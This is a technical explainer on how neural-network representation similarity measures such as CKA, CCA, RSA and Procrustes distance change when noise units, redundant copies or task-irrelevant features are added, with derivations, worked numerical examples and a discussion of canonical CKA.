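# How CKA, CCA and related measures of neural network similarity respond to irrelevant added features

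## What the measures compare, and the objection from useless features

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number called its activation. Together, a layer's activations form its representation of the input. Two networks can give the same answers and still represent their inputs differently, so researchers who want to know whether two networks have learned the same thing compare representations as well as outputs. They do this to track how a network changes during training, study the effects of extra width or depth, and compare artificial networks with brain recordings.

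Most of these comparisons end in a single score. Many researchers use canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s, and many others use centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed CKA for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* because they found CCA inadequate. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) objected to both measures in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They argued that such scores do not distinguish features that a network has learned and uses from features that are useless or even random. The strength of this objection depends on the measure and on what counts as a useless feature.

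### Representations as tables of numbers

Suppose a layer with two units processes four pictures. Unit 1 responds more strongly to animals than to vehicles, and unit 2 responds to brightness.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, centered | Unit 2, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White cat | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Black cat | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| White truck | 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Black truck | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

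Centering subtracts each column's mean. The last two columns are the representation matrix $X$, which has one row for each of the $n = 4$ inputs and $d = 2$ columns, called features. A feature is usually the activation of one unit.

Suppose a second network sees the same pictures. Its first unit computes the sum of the two centered features, and its second computes brightness minus animal, so its matrix $Y$ has the columns (2, 0, 0, −2) and (0, −2, 2, 0). Each of its units correlates with each unit in the first network at 0.71 in absolute size, so no unit has a counterpart. But if we plot the four pictures as points in a plane, the second network produces the same square as the first, turned by 45 degrees and enlarged, which a unit-by-unit comparison would miss.

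Real networks pose the same difficulty on a larger scale. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so column 7 of one matrix need not correspond to column 7 of another. Reordering the columns does not solve the problem either. Kornblith and colleagues cite earlier work that searched two networks for sets of units that could reproduce each other and found only very small sets in the middle layers. However, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that when two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, the individual units that the task uses must also match, apart from rescaling. For every unit to have a match, the task must be hard enough to use all of them. In practice, networks tend to have spare units, which are the subject here.

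### The basic measures

Let $X$ have $d_X$ features and $Y$ have $d_Y$, both centered and computed on the same $n$ inputs. The squared Frobenius norm $\lVert A\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix $A$.

**Linear CKA** starts from the $n \times n$ table $XX^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product between the representations of inputs $i$ and $j$. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two such tables, each read as one long list of numbers:

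$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

The second form gives the same number by comparing features. Its numerator sums the squared dot products between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$. For the cats and trucks, $YY^\top$ is twice $XX^\top$, so CKA is 1. Below, "CKA" means the linear version. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with other kernels in most experiments.

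**CCA** looks for a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as highly as possible. That correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and goes on until it has used up the narrower representation, which has $p=\min(d_X,d_Y)$ features. Two summaries are common:

$$\text{mean CCA}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i,\qquad \text{mean squared CCA}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2=\frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p}.$$

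Here $Q_X$ is an orthonormal basis for the columns of $X$, meaning a set of perpendicular, unit-length columns that can be combined to produce every column of $X$; $Q_Y$ is the same for $Y$. Two variants are designed to keep minor directions from dominating the average. SVCCA first discards the directions of lowest variance, usually keeping enough directions to explain 99 percent of the variance. PWCCA keeps every direction but weights each correlation by how much of the activations in $X$ its direction accounts for.

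**Linear predictivity** is the share of variance in one representation that a linear regression from the other explains. Predicting $X$ from $Y$ gives

$$R^2(Y\to X)=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}=\frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}.$$

Predicting $Y$ from $X$ generally gives a different score than predicting $X$ from $Y$, so a score is hard to interpret unless its direction is stated. The formula also measures fit on the same inputs used to find $B$, which inflates the scores of predictors with many features. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) therefore reports averages over five-fold cross-validation, which tests the regression on inputs not used to fit it.

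**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. It builds a table of distances between all pairs of inputs for each representation, then compares the two tables. Researchers can choose how to measure distance and how to compare the tables, so two papers that report "RSA" may have computed rather different things. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original proposal used Pearson correlation between inputs to build the tables and a rank correlation to compare them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) instead uses squared Euclidean distances and takes the cosine between the tables, which brings RSA close to CKA.

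**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** asks how near one can bring $X$ to $Y$ by rotating and reflecting it:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\left(\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*\right)^{1/2},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Zero means a perfect match. The right-hand form also works when the two widths differ.

These definitions differ mainly in which changes to a representation they ignore. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the points; reordering the units is one example. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. An invertible linear transformation recombines the features linearly in a way that can be undone, and it may stretch some directions and shrink others. The table follows Klabunde and colleagues for Procrustes distance and RSA on correlations, and Kornblith and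 colleagues for the rest.

| Measure | Ignores invertible linear maps? | Ignores orthogonal maps? | Ignores uniform scaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA, mean squared CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVCCA | Only if the retained directions stay the same | Yes | Yes |
| PWCCA | No | No | Yes |
| Linear predictivity | Only in the predicting representation | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes |
| RSA, cosine between squared Euclidean distances | No | Yes | Yes |
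| RSA, correlations between inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Procrustes distance | No | Yes | No, unless one first scales both matrices to the same norm |

The main dispute has been whether a measure should ignore invertible linear maps. The case in favor is that the next layer can undo any such map, since multiplying the activations by $A$ and the following weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training by gradient descent is sensitive to these maps, and that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large directions of variance, so a measure that ignores scale loses meaningful information. They also prove that if a measure ignores invertible linear maps, any two representations whose rank equals the number of inputs get the same score when compared with any third. The measure therefore can't distinguish between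 such representations, which can occur once there are at least as many features as inputs.

The same paper writes both CKA and CCA in terms of overlaps between principal directions. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal directions of $X$ and $Y$ across inputs, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be the variances along them, up to a constant. Mean squared CCA is the sum of all the squared overlaps $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$, divided by $p$. CKA weights each squared overlap by $\lambda_i\mu_j$ before summing and normalizing. CCA therefore counts a useless feature as one full direction whatever its variance, while the same feature has little effect on CKA if its variance is tiny and can dominate CKA if its variance is large.

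### The objection

To illustrate their objection, Bansal and colleagues imagine adding 1,000 random Gaussian coordinates to a representation with $d$ features. They observe that this lowers CKA, even though the new representation does not differ meaningfully from the old one. A later layer can still do everything it could do with the original by giving the new coordinates zero weight.

CKA falls because the table $XX^\top$ is a sum with one term for each feature, $\sum_j x_jx_j^\top$, where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column. Appending a matrix $Z$ of noise columns turns it into $XX^\top+ZZ^\top$. Unless $ZZ^\top$ is proportional to $XX^\top$, the new table points in a different direction and the cosine between the two drops below 1. For example, adding a third unit with activations (1, −1, −1, 1) to the cats-and-trucks layer lowers its CKA with the original layer from 1 to 0.82.

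None of the transformations in the table above covers this change. Appending a column alters the width, and removing it is a projection, which has no inverse. Bansal and colleagues use this to question the whole standard list of invariances. Projecting out spurious coordinates preserves the quality of a representation but changes CKA. Shuffling the pixels of an image is an orthogonal transformation, so it leaves CKA unchanged, although it destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional network relies on. Bansal and colleagues prefer model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and measures the loss in performance. They acknowledge that the result then depends on the choice of task.

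Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take the example of a thousand pure noise units seriously, even though such units would be strange to find in a trained network. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, they studied networks with one hidden layer and a broad class of weight changes that leave the network's function exactly the same. Each of these changes affects the hidden features through some combination of adding, duplicating and scaling features, or undoing these steps. The simplest addition is a unit whose outgoing weight is zero.

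Their worked example is XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found several two-unit solutions, which fell into two families with nearly uncorrelated similarity tables. Theiss and colleagues then took a solution from one family, added a unit with zero outgoing weight, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. The network's function did not change, but its similarity table moved close to that of the other family. They call the part of the table that comes from features needed to compute the function essential, and the remainder auxiliary. In this example, the match with the other family came almost entirely from the auxiliary part.

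Because the proof adds a unit by hand, it shows what can happen but not how much auxiliary geometry ordinary training leaves behind. The same paper derives conditions under which choosing the solution with the smallest norm removes the ambiguity, and common training penalties on large weights push roughly toward that solution. The danger is more immediate when someone optimizes the similarity score itself. Qian and Pehlevan wanted to train recurrent networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalizing similarity to it. They noticed that a network could satisfy a CKA or RSA penalty by keeping the reference solution intact in a few dimensions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity, so they chose a different penalty.

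### What "irrelevant" covers

An irrelevant feature is one that the rest of the network does not need for its task. This definition covers several different kinds of feature, and a remedy for one kind may not work for another.

Noise may be fixed for each input, so that each picture has its own random value, which is the same every time the picture is shown. Showing the picture again then gives no new information, and averaging over repeats does not reduce the noise. Strictly, this is the case that Bansal and colleagues describe, since they write the enlarged representation as a function of the input.

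Noise may instead differ each time an input is presented, as it does in recordings from neurons or in a network that switches units off at random while it runs. Averaging over $r$ independent presentations divides the variance of this noise by $r$, so ten repeats leave a tenth of it. Most trained networks, run in the ordinary way, produce identical activations every time, so averaging changes nothing.

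A feature may also record a real property of the input that the task does not require. If the first network above only has to tell cats from trucks, its brightness unit is irrelevant in this sense. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, solve this case exactly for networks with two linear layers. They divide the directions in which inputs can vary into those that matter for the task, those that occur in the data but do not matter, and those that never occur. When the inputs vary in more directions than the targets require, the first layer can represent the extra directions in almost any form, provided the second layer can cancel them. To show how loose this constraint is, they build a network that places items correctly in a hierarchy while its hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant.

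Two networks given the same pictures may both encode a useless feature such as brightness, even if one sorts animals and the other reads license plates. The shared feature then raises their measured similarity, whereas independent noise would do so only by chance.

The remaining case is redundant copies of a feature. If a layer contains a feature $k$ times, the copies together contribute $k\,xx^\top$ to the similarity table, the same as a single copy multiplied by $\sqrt{k}$. Yamins and Nayebi point out that RSA and CKA are sensitive to the number of copies, while a linear regression can compensate by reweighting. Each copy is irrelevant only in the sense that the network can do without that one, since it may fail if it loses them all.

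The effect also depends on whether one or both representations have useless features. In the thought experiment, only one receives noise, and the question is how far the score falls. When two networks each have their own useless features, the noise dilutes whatever they share, which can lower the score. But with a limited number of inputs, the two sets of noise also correlate slightly by chance, and across a thousand features on each side these small correlations add up and can raise the score. In its review of earlier work, *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of features to inputs and can report spurious similarity.

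### Two demands on a measure

The objection can be stated as two requirements. Adding useless features should not lower the measured similarity of representations that are alike, and it should not raise the measured similarity of representations that are unlike. Meeting only one requirement is trivial, since a measure that always returns 1 meets the first and a measure that always returns 0 meets the second. The theorem about invertible linear maps shows that CCA can behave like the measure that always returns 1, because it returns a high score for any set of independent features when there are as many of them as inputs.

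A reader may reasonably reject the requirement that useless additions never lower a similarity score. Kornblith and colleagues call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it is not clear which aspects of a representation a measure should focus on. Someone who studies how many dimensions a population of neurons occupies, or how far apart it places its stimuli, wants every feature counted, including those that nothing downstream uses. For that purpose, adding a thousand noisy units to a layer changes its representation, and a measure should register the change. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a measure's invariances implicitly fix the family of predictors through which it compares two representations. This helps explain the disagreement, since an arbitrary linear readout can ignore a noise column, while a rotation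 cannot discard it.

The requirement that useless features never raise a similarity score is more compelling when those features are noise, since two unrelated networks shouldn't look alike merely because both are wide. The case is less clear when the features encode properties of the input. Two networks that both encode brightness do have something in common, and whether that should count depends on the purpose of the study, so a formula can't settle it.

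### A running example

The following sections use one example to quantify these effects. A representation $X$ has 512 features, the width of the last stage of a standard ResNet-18, the image classifier on which Bansal and colleagues ran most of their smaller experiments. A second block, $Z$, has 1,000 Gaussian noise features, independent of $X$ and of one another and fixed for each input. Each noise feature has the same variance as the average original feature unless stated otherwise. The enlarged representation $[X\;Z]$ thus has 1,512 features, and noise makes up 66 percent of its total variance. Comparing $X$ with $[X\;Z]$ tests whether useless features lower a score that should be 1, and comparing two unrelated representations with and without noise tests whether such features raise a score that should be near 0.

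The number of inputs is either 2,000 or 10,000. With the noise included, there are 1,512 features, or about 0.76 per input at 2,000 inputs and 0.15 at 10,000. Both ratios are deliberately below 1, because with only 1,500 inputs, a regression on the 1,512 features would fit any centered column perfectly on those same inputs.

The example does not yet specify how evenly the variance of the original 512 features is spread across directions. The participation ratio measures this as the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. It ranges from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to 512, when the variance is spread equally across 512 directions. Suppose $X$ has a participation ratio of 20. Appending the noise raises it to about 162, an eightfold increase in apparent dimensionality, although the layer can do nothing new.

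## How much added features change CKA and RSA

Adding irrelevant features to a layer lowers its CKA with the original layer, and a short formula gives the size of the drop. The same thousand noise features can lower the score from 1 to 0.58 or only to 0.96, depending on how evenly the original layer's variance is spread across directions.

### CKA with noise appended

Let $Y=[X\;Z]$, where $Z$ holds $m$ columns of independent noise, each with variance $s^2$. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of $X$, which are the variances along its principal directions. Splitting $Y$ into its two blocks turns the terms of CKA into

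$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2=\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Z^\top X\rVert_F^2,$$

$$\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2+2\lVert Z^\top X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Z^\top Z\rVert_F^2.$$

Now divide everything by $n^2$ and let the number of inputs grow. $X^\top X/n$ approaches the covariance matrix, whose squared norm is $\sum\lambda_i^2$. $Z^\top Z/n$ approaches $s^2$ times the identity, with squared norm $ms^4$. $Z^\top X/n$ goes to zero, because the noise has no covariance with the original features. This leaves

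$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,[X\;Z])\;\to\;\frac{\sum\lambda_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum\lambda_i^2\,\left(\sum\lambda_i^2+ms^4\right)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+ms^4/\sum\lambda_i^2}}.$$

The fourth power appears because CKA compares dot products between inputs. For two different inputs, the noise adds a random number with mean zero and variance $ms^4$ to their dot product. The original dot products have a mean square of $\sum\lambda_i^2$. CKA therefore behaves like the ordinary correlation between a signal and a noisy copy of it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves a result of the same form for a random residual added to the distances between inputs. The residual divides CKA by $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\varsigma^2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the residual and $\varsigma$ measures the spread of the distances. When $\sigma^2/\varsigma^2$ is small, the fractional loss in CKA is about half that ratio.

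The formula is easier to read in terms of the participation ratio (PR). If $r$ is the total variance of the noise divided by the total variance of $X$, then

$$\frac{ms^4}{\sum\lambda_i^2}=r^2\,\frac{\mathrm{PR}(X)}{m}.$$

Added noise changes CKA and RSA most for layers whose variance is spread evenly across many directions. For a given total variance, noise also changes them more when it is concentrated in a few features than when it is spread across many.

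### The numbers for the running example

If the 512 original features are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, then $\sum\lambda_i^2=512$ and $ms^4=1{,}000$, so CKA is $1/\sqrt{1+1000/512}=0.58$. If the total variance is still 512 but the participation ratio is 20, the sum of squared eigenvalues rises to $512^2/20\approx13{,}107$, and the same noise lowers CKA only to 0.96. Tripling the noise's standard deviation in this second case multiplies $s^4$ by 81 and lowers CKA to 0.37.

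| Original features | Added noise | CKA, many inputs | CKA, 10,000 inputs | CKA, 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR 512 | 1,000 columns of average variance | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| PR 20 | 1,000 columns of average variance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| PR 20 | 1,000 columns, standard deviation tripled | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| PR 20 | 1 column with the variance of 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

A representation with 20 equally strong directions, each with variance 25.6, has a participation ratio of 20. A noise column with variance 1 is weak by comparison, so it takes about 3,100 of them to lower CKA to 0.9. When all 512 directions have variance 1, about 120 columns are enough. The last row of the table shows the opposite extreme, in which a single irrelevant unit with very high variance reduces the similarity almost to zero.

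Trained layers probably resemble the second row more than the first. *Geometric Stability* (2026) generates synthetic data to match the next-to-last layers of trained networks, using a spectrum in which the $i$-th variance is proportional to $i^{-1.5}$. With 512 directions, that spectrum has a participation ratio of only 5.3, and adding a thousand noise columns of average variance would lower CKA only to 0.99. Variance can be even more concentrated in language models. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that changes in CKA from layer to layer in LLaMA-2 and similar models closely followed the top three principal components, but the match disappeared when the comparison included the top ten.

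Bansal and colleagues' thought experiment is right about the direction of the change, but the size of the change depends on the variance of the thousand added coordinates relative to the layer's leading directions. Standardizing every feature to unit variance before computing CKA can make the problem worse, because it gives useless low-variance units the same variance as the rest.

If the noise differs each time an input appears, averaging over presentations quickly reduces its effect, because CKA depends on the square of the noise variance. Averaging ten presentations in the third row would divide $s^4$ by 100 and raise CKA from 0.37 to 0.97.

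### What a limited number of inputs adds

The last two columns of the table include terms that vanish only when inputs are plentiful. With $n$ inputs, two independent columns of unit variance have a squared sample covariance of about $1/n$. That is tiny, but there are 512,000 pairs of one original and one noise column. Writing $T=\sum\lambda_i$ for the total variance of $X$, and assuming Gaussian features, the three terms become approximately

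$$\frac{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2}{n^2}\approx\sum\lambda_i^2+\frac{T^2}{n},\qquad \frac{\lVert Z^\top X\rVert_F^2}{n^2}\approx\frac{ms^2T}{n},\qquad \frac{\lVert Z^\top Z\rVert_F^2}{n^2}\approx ms^4+\frac{m^2s^4}{n}.$$

For 512 features of equal variance and 2,000 inputs, these come to about 643, 256 and 1,500. CKA is then

$$\frac{643+256}{\sqrt{643\,(643+2\cdot256+1500)}}\approx0.69.$$

With 10,000 inputs the same calculation gives 0.61, so someone who computed the uncorrected score on 2,000 inputs would underestimate the harm done by the noise.

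The bias can be upward or downward. With few inputs, the noise table $ZZ^\top$ has large diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere, so it looks increasingly like a multiple of the identity matrix as noise features are added. The table of a layer with evenly spread variance also looks like this, so its similarity score rises. A layer with a few dominant directions has a very different table, and its score falls slightly, from 0.96 to 0.95. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) attributes the dependence on width to the large diagonal entries and notes that uncorrected CKA tends toward 1, even for unrelated random matrices, as the number of features per input grows.

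### The price of ignoring quiet directions

A measure that barely changes when someone adds low-variance noise will also barely change when someone removes low-variance signal. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived how much CKA falls when random noise of equal variance replaces one principal component of a dataset. The score drops from 1 to about

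$$1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum\lambda_i^2}.$$

In a layer with a participation ratio of 20, scrambling a direction that carries 1 percent of the variance lowers the similarity score by only 0.002. The drop would be the same even if the task depended entirely on that direction. Cloos and colleagues checked the formula on recordings from five experiments with monkeys and found a close match.

They also started with a synthetic dataset of random numbers, used gradient-based optimization to make it more similar to a neural recording according to a chosen measure, and tracked which features of the recording it acquired. When they optimized CKA, the dataset acquired the recording's leading component first and the weaker ones only at very high scores. For recordings from the frontal eye field, a region involved in directing gaze, CKA came close to 1 while a decoder was still less accurate on the synthetic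 data than on the real recording at identifying whether the animal was attending to color or motion.

Procrustes distance strikes a different balance. Its cosine form, called normalized Bures similarity, divides $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$ by the square root of the product of the two total variances. With appended noise and many inputs, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{T}{T+ms^2}}.$$

The Procrustes score depends only on total variance here. It is 0.58 for the first, second and fourth rows of the table, where CKA ranges from 0.11 to 0.96, and 0.23 for the third. Procrustes therefore captures more of the low-variance signal than CKA does, as Cloos and colleagues found when they optimized it. But in layers with a few high-variance directions, useless features of ordinary size lower Procrustes much more than CKA.

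This contrast also explains two findings that seem to conflict. Cloos and colleagues optimized both measures together on one dataset and found that CKA can be high while the Procrustes score is low. Yamins and Nayebi prove that a linear CKA near 1 guarantees a good Procrustes fit after rescaling, but in wide layers the guarantee requires CKA to be extremely close to 1. In the second row of the table, where CKA is 0.96, their bound allows up to 82 percent of the enlarged layer's variance to go unmatched. The actual unmatched share is 66 percent, and all of that variance is noise.

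### Noise in a comparison between two networks

So far the comparison has been between a layer and its own enlarged version. If $W$ is a different network's representation of the same inputs, then with many inputs

$$\mathrm{CKA}(W,[X\;Z])\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(W,X)}{\sqrt{1+ms^4/\sum\lambda_i^2}}.$$

The noise multiplies the true similarity by a factor that does not depend on $W$. If both networks have independent noise, the similarity is multiplied by one such factor for each network. Two identical layers that each have 512 equal directions and 1,000 independent noise columns would score $0.58^2\approx0.34$.

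Noise can change how models rank as well as their individual scores. When a researcher compares twenty models with one brain recording, noise in the recording lowers all twenty scores by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. Noise in the models lowers each score by a different proportion, so a model whose layer is noisier, or has its variance spread more evenly across dimensions, can rank below one that is actually less similar to the recording.

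Irrelevant features that two networks share raise CKA. For example, two layers with nothing in common might each have a participation ratio of 20 and a total variance of 512. Adding the same feature to both, such as image brightness, raises their CKA from near 0 to 0.5 if the feature's variance is about 114, or 18 percent of each layer's new total.

### When a network is trained to look different

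Qian and Pehlevan trained their recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step and feed their activity back into themselves, on small tasks modeled on neuroscience experiments. One task was to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected, another to remember three bits, and a third to hold an angle in memory. Networks trained in the usual way reached essentially the same solution to each task, even from different starting points. To find other solutions, Qian and Pehlevan penalized similarity to a reference network, but only in the part of the activity that the output weights cancel, since any two networks that give the right answers must agree on the rest.

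To measure the loophole described earlier, in which irrelevant activity surrounds an intact copy of the old solution, Qian and Pehlevan consider a reference $X$ whose activity occupies only $k$ dimensions. The penalized network's activity, $Y$, contains the same $k$ dimensions, rotated, along with $d$ columns of independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each of the $P$ rows is one moment in one trial. As $\sigma$ grows, the noise dominates both the numerator and the denominator of CKA, and they arrive at

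$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\approx\frac{\lVert X\rVert_F^2}{\sqrt{P}\,\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F}\le\sqrt{\frac{k}{P}}.$$

The ratio $\lVert X\rVert_F^2/\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F$ is the square root of the participation ratio, which cannot exceed $k$. The limit is above zero only because random noise overlaps slightly with any set of features when the number of rows is finite.

The derivation assumes that the old solution occupies few dimensions, that the noise is strong enough for every lower power of $\sigma$ to drop out, and that $ZZ^\top/d$ is close to the identity matrix. The last assumption requires more noise columns than rows, which was not the situation in their own experiments. Their networks had 128 units, and a batch of 32 trials with 100 time steps each has 3,200 rows. Without that assumption, the factor $1/\sqrt{P}$ becomes

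$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{P(P+d)}},$$

which is smaller. The bound therefore still holds, and the loophole is wider than the bound suggests. For an old solution with three dimensions and 125 noise columns, the original bound is 0.03, while the sharper one is 0.006. Activity that changes smoothly over time would give somewhat higher values, because neighboring rows are not independent.

A low CKA score can't show that a network has found a new solution, especially if the network was trained to have a low score. Qian and Pehlevan instead penalized linear predictivity from the new network to the reference. This measure stays at 1 as long as the new network still contains the whole old solution.

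### RSA depends on whether the mean is removed

They make a similar argument about RSA, in the version that takes the cosine between two tables of squared Euclidean distances. Here the last step does not hold. When there are many noise columns, the noise places every pair of inputs at nearly the same distance, so the second table becomes a constant everywhere off the diagonal. Qian and Pehlevan correctly reduce the cosine to

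$$\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}D_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne j}D_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{P(P-1)}},$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between inputs $i$ and $j$ in the reference network. They then give its size as $1/P$. But there are $P(P-1)$ terms in each sum, and dividing through by that number leaves the mean distance divided by the root mean square distance. This ratio does not shrink as inputs are added. For Gaussian activations it equals

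$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2/\mathrm{PR}(X)}},$$

which is 0.58 when all the variance lies along one direction and 0.95 when the participation ratio is 20. It can be small only if a few pairs of inputs account for nearly all of the distance. Noise of this kind therefore can't push the cosine arbitrarily close to zero, as the paper states. The mistake has no effect on their experiments, which did not use an RSA penalty.

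The conclusion does hold if one compares the tables with Pearson correlation, which subtracts the mean from each table first. The constant then disappears, and only the differences between pairs count. For Gaussian features and many inputs, the variance of the squared distances is $8\sum\lambda_i^2$ in the original layer, and the noise adds $8ms^4$. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+ms^4/\sum\lambda_i^2}},$$

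exactly the formula for CKA. As the noise grows, it goes to zero.

| Original features and added noise | Cosine between distance tables | Pearson correlation between distance tables |
|---|---|---|
| PR 512, 1,000 columns of average variance | 0.999 | 0.58 |
| PR 20, 1,000 columns of average variance | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PR 20, standard deviation tripled | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The cosine stays steady because all distances are positive, which makes any two distance tables point in roughly the same direction. Two unrelated Gaussian layers with a participation ratio of 20 already score 0.91, so this steadiness is not an advantage. If a paper reports "RSA" without saying whether it removed the mean, readers can't tell which column applies.

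Independent noise is also a mild case, since features chosen to change an RSA score can move it to almost any value. Theiss and colleagues measure RSA as the Pearson correlation between tables of dot products and study the range of scores possible for networks that compute the same function. For networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, the range widens with every added unit until it reaches a limit, which is the same for every function. If the test inputs have enough dimensions, as images usually do, the widest range is from nearly −1 to nearly 1 for any reference table. With 100 test inputs, 4,949 extra units are always enough to reach the limit.

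### Redundant copies

Duplicating a useful feature can distort CKA even more than adding noise. Yamins and Nayebi construct two networks that compute the same function from two uncorrelated features of equal variance. The first network has $M$ copies of feature 1 and one of feature 2, and the second has one copy of feature 1 and $M$ of feature 2. In each network, the copies divide the original outgoing weight among themselves, so the next layer receives exactly what it did before. An invertible linear map connects the two hidden layers. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the similarity tables of the individual features, the networks' tables are $Mq_1+q_2$ and $q_1+Mq_2$, and their cosine is

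$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}.$$

Two copies give 0.80, and ten give about 0.20. As $M$ grows, the score goes to zero although nothing about the computation has changed.

The score falls this far only if the two networks duplicate different features. If the first network has ten copies of one feature and the second has no duplicates, CKA is 0.77, and more copies can't take it below 0.71. If both networks have ten copies of both features, CKA remains 1. Duplication in one network can lower CKA much further when there are more features. In the running example with 512 equal features, adding a thousand copies of a single feature lowers it to 0.07, compared with 0.58 for a thousand noise columns. The copies have a larger effect because they all add variance along one direction, while independent noise columns spread it across many.

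The same arithmetic applies to brain recordings, where the choice of recording location can have the same effect as duplicating features. Yamins and Nayebi consider a brain area made up of $K$ patches that respond to different things, with similarity tables that are equally strong and unrelated to one another. Recordings from an electrode array in one patch have an RSA score of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the whole area, or 0.25 for 16 patches. Recording more neurons from the same patch makes this score more precise but does not correct it.

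### Canonical CKA

Yamins and Nayebi propose removing copies and arbitrary scale before computing the score. They start with a minimal description of the step from one layer to the next. To get it, they merge duplicate features into one, adding up their outgoing weights, and then drop any feature whose total outgoing weight is zero. They move units with constant activity into the next layer's bias. The remaining features are the ones the function needs, and there are two ways to build a similarity table from them.

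The simpler way gives every feature one equal vote. If $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are the remaining features' activations across the inputs, the table is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{f_jf_j^\top}{\lVert f_j\rVert^2},$$

which one then centers and compares by cosine as in ordinary CKA. For the two networks with mismatched copies, both tables are identical and the score is 1, whatever $M$ is. A thousand noise units with zero outgoing weight also disappear.

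The other way, which applies to ReLU networks, is to weight each feature by how much the computation uses it. One version multiplies the size of the feature's activations by the size of its outgoing weights. Doubling a unit's activation while halving its outgoing weights changes neither the network's function nor this product. The idea follows the minimum-norm rule of Theiss and colleagues. It requires expressing both networks' outgoing weights in the same coordinates, since the next layers may also differ by a linear map.

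Yamins and Nayebi prove that either version of canonical CKA equals 1 when two networks match up to a linear map at two adjacent layers, provided their minimal descriptions are unique. They prove uniqueness for almost all parameter settings, but only by assuming a condition that they acknowledge may fail in architectures with tied weights or fixed bottlenecks. When the match is approximate, canonical CKA approaches 1 as the errors shrink, at a rate that depends on constants specific to the family of networks.

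The method is harder to apply to a trained network because training rarely produces exact duplicates or outgoing weights of exactly zero. Under equal votes, a noise unit is excluded if its outgoing weight is zero but counts fully if that weight is one millionth. A thousand units with such tiny weights would bring the equal-variance example back to 0.58. The weighted version is safer here because it changes smoothly. Both versions need the network's weights as well as its activations, so neither can be used on a brain recording, and neither can restore features that the electrodes missed.

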